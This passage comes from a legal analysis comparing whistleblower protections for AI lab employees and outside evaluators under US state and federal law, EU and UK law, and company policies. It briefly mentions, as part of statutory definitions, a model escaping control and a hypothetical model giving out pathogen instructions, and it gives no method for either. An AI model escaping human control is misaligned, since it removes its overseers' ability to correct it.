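| EU Whistleblower Directive, in force, and covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and directors | Breaches of listed EU laws | The employer, authorities | Yes, on conditions | Compensation under national law |
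| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, in force | Employees and other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to anyone's health or safety | The employer, listed regulators, others | Yes, on conditions | Compensation with no upper limit |

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, suggest the Hugging Face break-in as a test of these laws. They think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, because private-sector workers are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing.

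### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies may not stop certain employees from reporting dangers, or punish them for it. The ban covers contracts as well as company policies, so a confidentiality agreement cannot override it.

An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.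 The Hugging Face break-in was a kind of incident this definition covers, but an employee who foresaw it would have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

An employee can also report a breach of the state's new transparency rules, and this may be the more useful protection. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may mislead people about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, a safety researcher can report this without showing that anyone is in danger. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

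Critics object mainly to how few people the law covers. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer on another team who sees the same evidence may not. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still welcomes parts of the law, including its secure channel for raising concerns and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

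Existing California law narrows the gap for employees. It protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, according to a California State Senate analysis, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke the transparency rules, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. The critics have a stronger case about contractors, because someone hired to test a model's safeguards does the work that SB 53 is about but has neither its protection nor the general one.

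SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another safety employee with the power to investigate, but it does not protect publication. It also does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have protected Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026 for his conversations with METR.

The public may learn little from the official reports either. The California Legislature exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law because, it said, they might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". From January 2027 the attorney general must send lawmakers a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the reports, so the public might learn how many employees reported dangers but not which companies they worked for.

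### New York's broader test of danger

New York protects more people, for more kinds of danger, through section 740 of its Labor Law. This general employment law, which the state widened in 2022, covers employees, former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors, at AI companies and elsewhere. They can report anything they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as an exception because most states protect only reports of legal violations.

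Employees in New York normally have to try to tell their employer about a problem before they report it to a public body, unless, for example, they reasonably fear that a supervisor would destroy the evidence. A court can order reinstatement and lost pay, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The employee in the Hugging Face example would have had a better chance under this law than under SB 53's danger test, though a judge might doubt that a break-in at a software company threatens public health or safety.

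New duties for AI companies also make the older laws more useful. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). An employee who reveals that a company failed to report such an incident is therefore reporting a breach of the law. No such general duty exists nationally. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). An employee who reveals that behaviour may then have no violation to report, unless the company has also deceived its customers or investors.

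### The proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, or security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

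The words "failure to appropriately respond" leave a small gap in protection. An employee who reports a danger on the day it is discovered, before the company has had time to respond, is not yet reporting a failure. A court would probably still protect a sensible first warning, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law covers it. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

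A person who wins would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill also forbids retaliation after someone has left, which should cover threats to a former employee's shares. Those shares can be worth far more than the salary. A researcher earning $400,000 a year who is out of work for a year would get $800,000 in double back pay. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

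The Senate bill has been in committee since its introduction, according to BillTrack50 (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its whistleblower section copies most of the Senate bill but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It also covers any disclosure that would qualify under the whistleblower law for federal government employees, which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The draft may therefore protect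 warnings about dangers that break no law. The sponsors don't seem to publicize this. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". An employee deciding whether to risk a career should not have to rely on a judge reading a cross-reference generously.

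The House draft could also take away some protection. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which might include SB 53's whistleblower rules. It would not override laws of general application, so New York's section 740 and California's older protection for employees who report legal violations would probably survive. In July 2026 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

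None of these proposals protects publication. Even if Congress passed them all, an employee who took the same warning to a newspaper would have no more protection than Boeing's auditors had.

### Evaluators who work for someone else

The proposals in Congress would leave most outside evaluators unprotected even when they report to a regulator. Under the U.S. Senate bill, an "employer" is someone who pays a person for work. METR pays its own staff, so if an employee reported OpenAI to the government, the bill would stop METR from punishing the employee but would not stop OpenAI from ending METR's access to its models.

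Paid testers might be slightly better protected. A person OpenAI hires as an independent contractor is plainly covered. An organisation it hires would have to argue that it counts as an independent contractor under the bill, which seems to be written for individuals. Outside directors would also have difficulty showing that they are covered, because they are usually neither employees nor contractors.

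Under separate provisions for auditors, the U.S. House of Representatives draft would require large developers to hire a licensed auditing organisation and give it the access it needs for the audit. Any confidentiality terms a developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information, and the auditor would have to describe any important limit on its work. If the auditor found that a breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the attorney general within seven days.

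These rules require auditors to criticise, not just permit them to. But auditors send their criticism to a government office, and the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests. An auditor would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by a model it had audited, but not from a developer's claim that it revealed the developer's secrets. The developer also still chooses which licensed auditor to hire.

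Americans who evaluate models for the government have better protection when they publish than anyone in a private laboratory. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save on hotels. The agency later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, because the law for federal employees protects disclosures of substantial and specific dangers, even to the press, unless a statute or a secrecy order specifically forbids them. The same law should protect staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would still have to be careful with company data, because another statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority.

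### When Europe protects publication

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors, and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work, and it forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract for services. If a developer cancelled an evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported the developer, the evaluator could therefore argue that the developer had no right to do so. It could not make that argument under the American laws.

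The Directive applies to breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A whistleblower can report an outright breach of these rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. But the Directive does not apply to a danger that the AI Act does not address unless another listed law covers it.

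People can report to the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office. Publication has protection in either of two situations:

- The whistleblower first reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in complicated cases.
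- The whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

After three months, the company may already have replaced the model. The exception for imminent danger helps in the worst cases, but the employee has to judge correctly whether it applies, and may not know if they were right until a court decides.

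A whistleblower who meets the conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, as long as the disclosure was reasonably necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights. Each member state enforces the Directive through its own law, and some go further. Irish law, for example, also protects reports of dangers to anyone's health or safety, and allows compensation of up to five years' pay for an unfairly dismissed employee. This matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all employ people in Dublin. An evaluator in California who has never worked in Europe probably could not rely on these protections.

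British law protects a narrower group of people but covers a broader range of dangers. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law. Workers who publish are protected only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. They must also have already reported the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. This last condition does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious".

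A safety researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters who publishes a warning therefore has a real, if uncertain, legal defence, while a colleague in California who publishes the same warning has almost none. But the British Act mainly regulates the relationship between workers and their own employer. It voids clauses that stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, but this does not apply to the confidentiality agreement between an AI company and a separate evaluation organisation.

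### American limits on silencing clauses

Several narrower American rules limit what a company can put in a contract, even where no whistleblower law protects the disclosure.

A rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids hindering anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. A restrictive clause in a company's agreements can break this rule even if the company never uses it. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up any whistleblower reward. The rule therefore also applies to privately held AI companies. A developer that raised money by lying about the safety of its models might be deceiving investors, so the rule could cover reports to the SEC about safety.

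In July 2024 whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI. They alleged in a letter to the SEC's chair that the company's agreements made no exception for reports of securities violations, required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about the allegations, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The SEC does not seem to have announced any penalty. Even a complete victory would only have freed former employees to speak to the SEC, and they would still have had to challenge the ban on public criticism separately.

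Federal trade secret law gives outside evaluators an immunity that most whistleblower laws do not. Since 2016, individuals have been immune from trade secret claims, whoever employs them, if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An evaluator at METR could therefore take a developer's secret to a state attorney general without being liable for misusing it. The immunity does not cover publishing the secret on a website. It also applies only to trade secret claims, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, though courts are often reluctant to punish someone for reporting a crime.

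The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over their pay or working conditions, and this covers some public speech. In 2023 the board that enforces the Act ruled that an employer breaks the law just by offering a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. The board often reverses itself when a new president changes its members, so this protection may not last. Supervisors, managers and independent contractors have no rights under the Act.

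The Act is also poorly suited to protecting criticism of a product. In a 1953 case, technicians in a labour dispute with a television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes, without mentioning the dispute. The station dismissed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals as a response to disloyalty. A group of AI researchers who complain publicly that they lack the time to test models safely might be protected, because the complaint concerns their working conditions. If they complain only that the model is dangerous, their case is closer to the technicians' and they are less likely to be protected.

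Since 2022, California has required separation agreements with a non-disparagement clause to leave the employee free to publicly discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment or discrimination. But AI safety researchers are often worried about something the company is legally entitled to do.

### The Right to Warn letter and company policies

The open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 others published in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this problem directly. The signatories had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six of them did not give their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

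- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that people had already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to let current and former staff criticise the company publicly about risks, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

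As conditions of the last promise, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

Developers have met this condition only in part. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Directors do not see reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. Employees can also go to the attorney general. But the law does not require a channel to an independent expert organisation, which the signatories wanted because a regulator might not understand the problem.

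Companies' own policies also mostly direct staff to raise concerns internally. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline, a promise not to retaliate and an assurance that staff may go to government agencies. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Google's public code of conduct encourages employees to speak up and forbids retaliation, but it is not specific to AI risk.

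Anthropic went further on public criticism in October 2024, when it added a promise to its safety policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. The promise meets the signatories' first request almost exactly, but it doesn't meet their last one, because Anthropic's confidentiality agreements still apply to anyone who needs to publish inside information to make their case.

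### Should authorities hear a warning first?

Sending a sensitive report to an authority first has advantages. Suppose an employee finds a way to get instructions for a pathogen from a model that millions of people use. An authority can ask the company to fix the problem before the method becomes public, and can demand documents that the employee never saw. It can also find out that the employee misunderstood the evidence, a mistake that is hard to correct once it has made headlines.

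The case is weaker when the authority lacks the power or the will to act. A federal official who receives a warning about a legal but dangerous system may have no law to enforce. Authorities can also fail to disclose what they know, as the FDA did with unfavourable antidepressant trials.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues for protecting a warning regardless of the channel, because American law punishes workers who report to the wrong audience. The argument is appealing when the warning contains nothing dangerous. For example, revealing that a company skipped a promised safety test doesn't help a terrorist. But the argument goes too far if it would equally protect someone who posted instructions for making a pathogen when a private report would have got them removed.

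The European approach of having people report to authorities before going public is a sensible compromise, but its deadlines are too long for AI. A law could require employees to report a danger to an authority first, then protect them if they publish a general description of it after perhaps 30 days without adequate action. They would still be allowed to disclose harmful technical details only to the authority. The law should also let them publish immediately if people are in immediate danger and need to know about it to protect themselves.

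### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Even an employee whose disclosure is protected has to show that it led to the punishment. Managers rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for a safety report, and the company holds most of the emails that might show it. Most American employers can also dismiss staff without giving a reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denied the accusation. An outsider can't tell from the timing alone who is right.

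The burden of proof can decide such a case. In many American retaliation cases, employees have to show that they would probably have kept their jobs if they had not complained. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

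Suppose a researcher reports a danger to the attorney general, and the company then dismisses the researcher for mishandling a document. A judge finds that the report played some part in the dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher over the document alone. The researcher would lose under the ordinary rule, because the company would probably have dismissed them anyway, but would win under SB 53, because a 60% chance is well short of clear and convincing evidence.

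The Senate bill and the House draft borrow a similar two-step test from a law that protects airline workers. The Supreme Court made such tests more useful to whistleblowers in 2024, when it ruled unanimously in a case against the bank UBS that a whistleblower under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The EU Directive helps whistleblowers even more, because once they show that they made a protected disclosure and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation and the employer has to justify it.

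A remedy also needs to be fast, since a researcher who wins after three years will have missed several generations of models. Under SB 53, an employee can ask for a temporary court order if they show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. In Britain, a dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal for similar temporary relief, but must apply within seven days.

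An American employee who reports to the authorities and then publishes loses much of this advantage. The company still cannot lawfully punish the employee for the report, but it can say that it dismissed them for publishing confidential information. If it would have dismissed anyone for doing that, it may have the clear and convincing evidence it needs.
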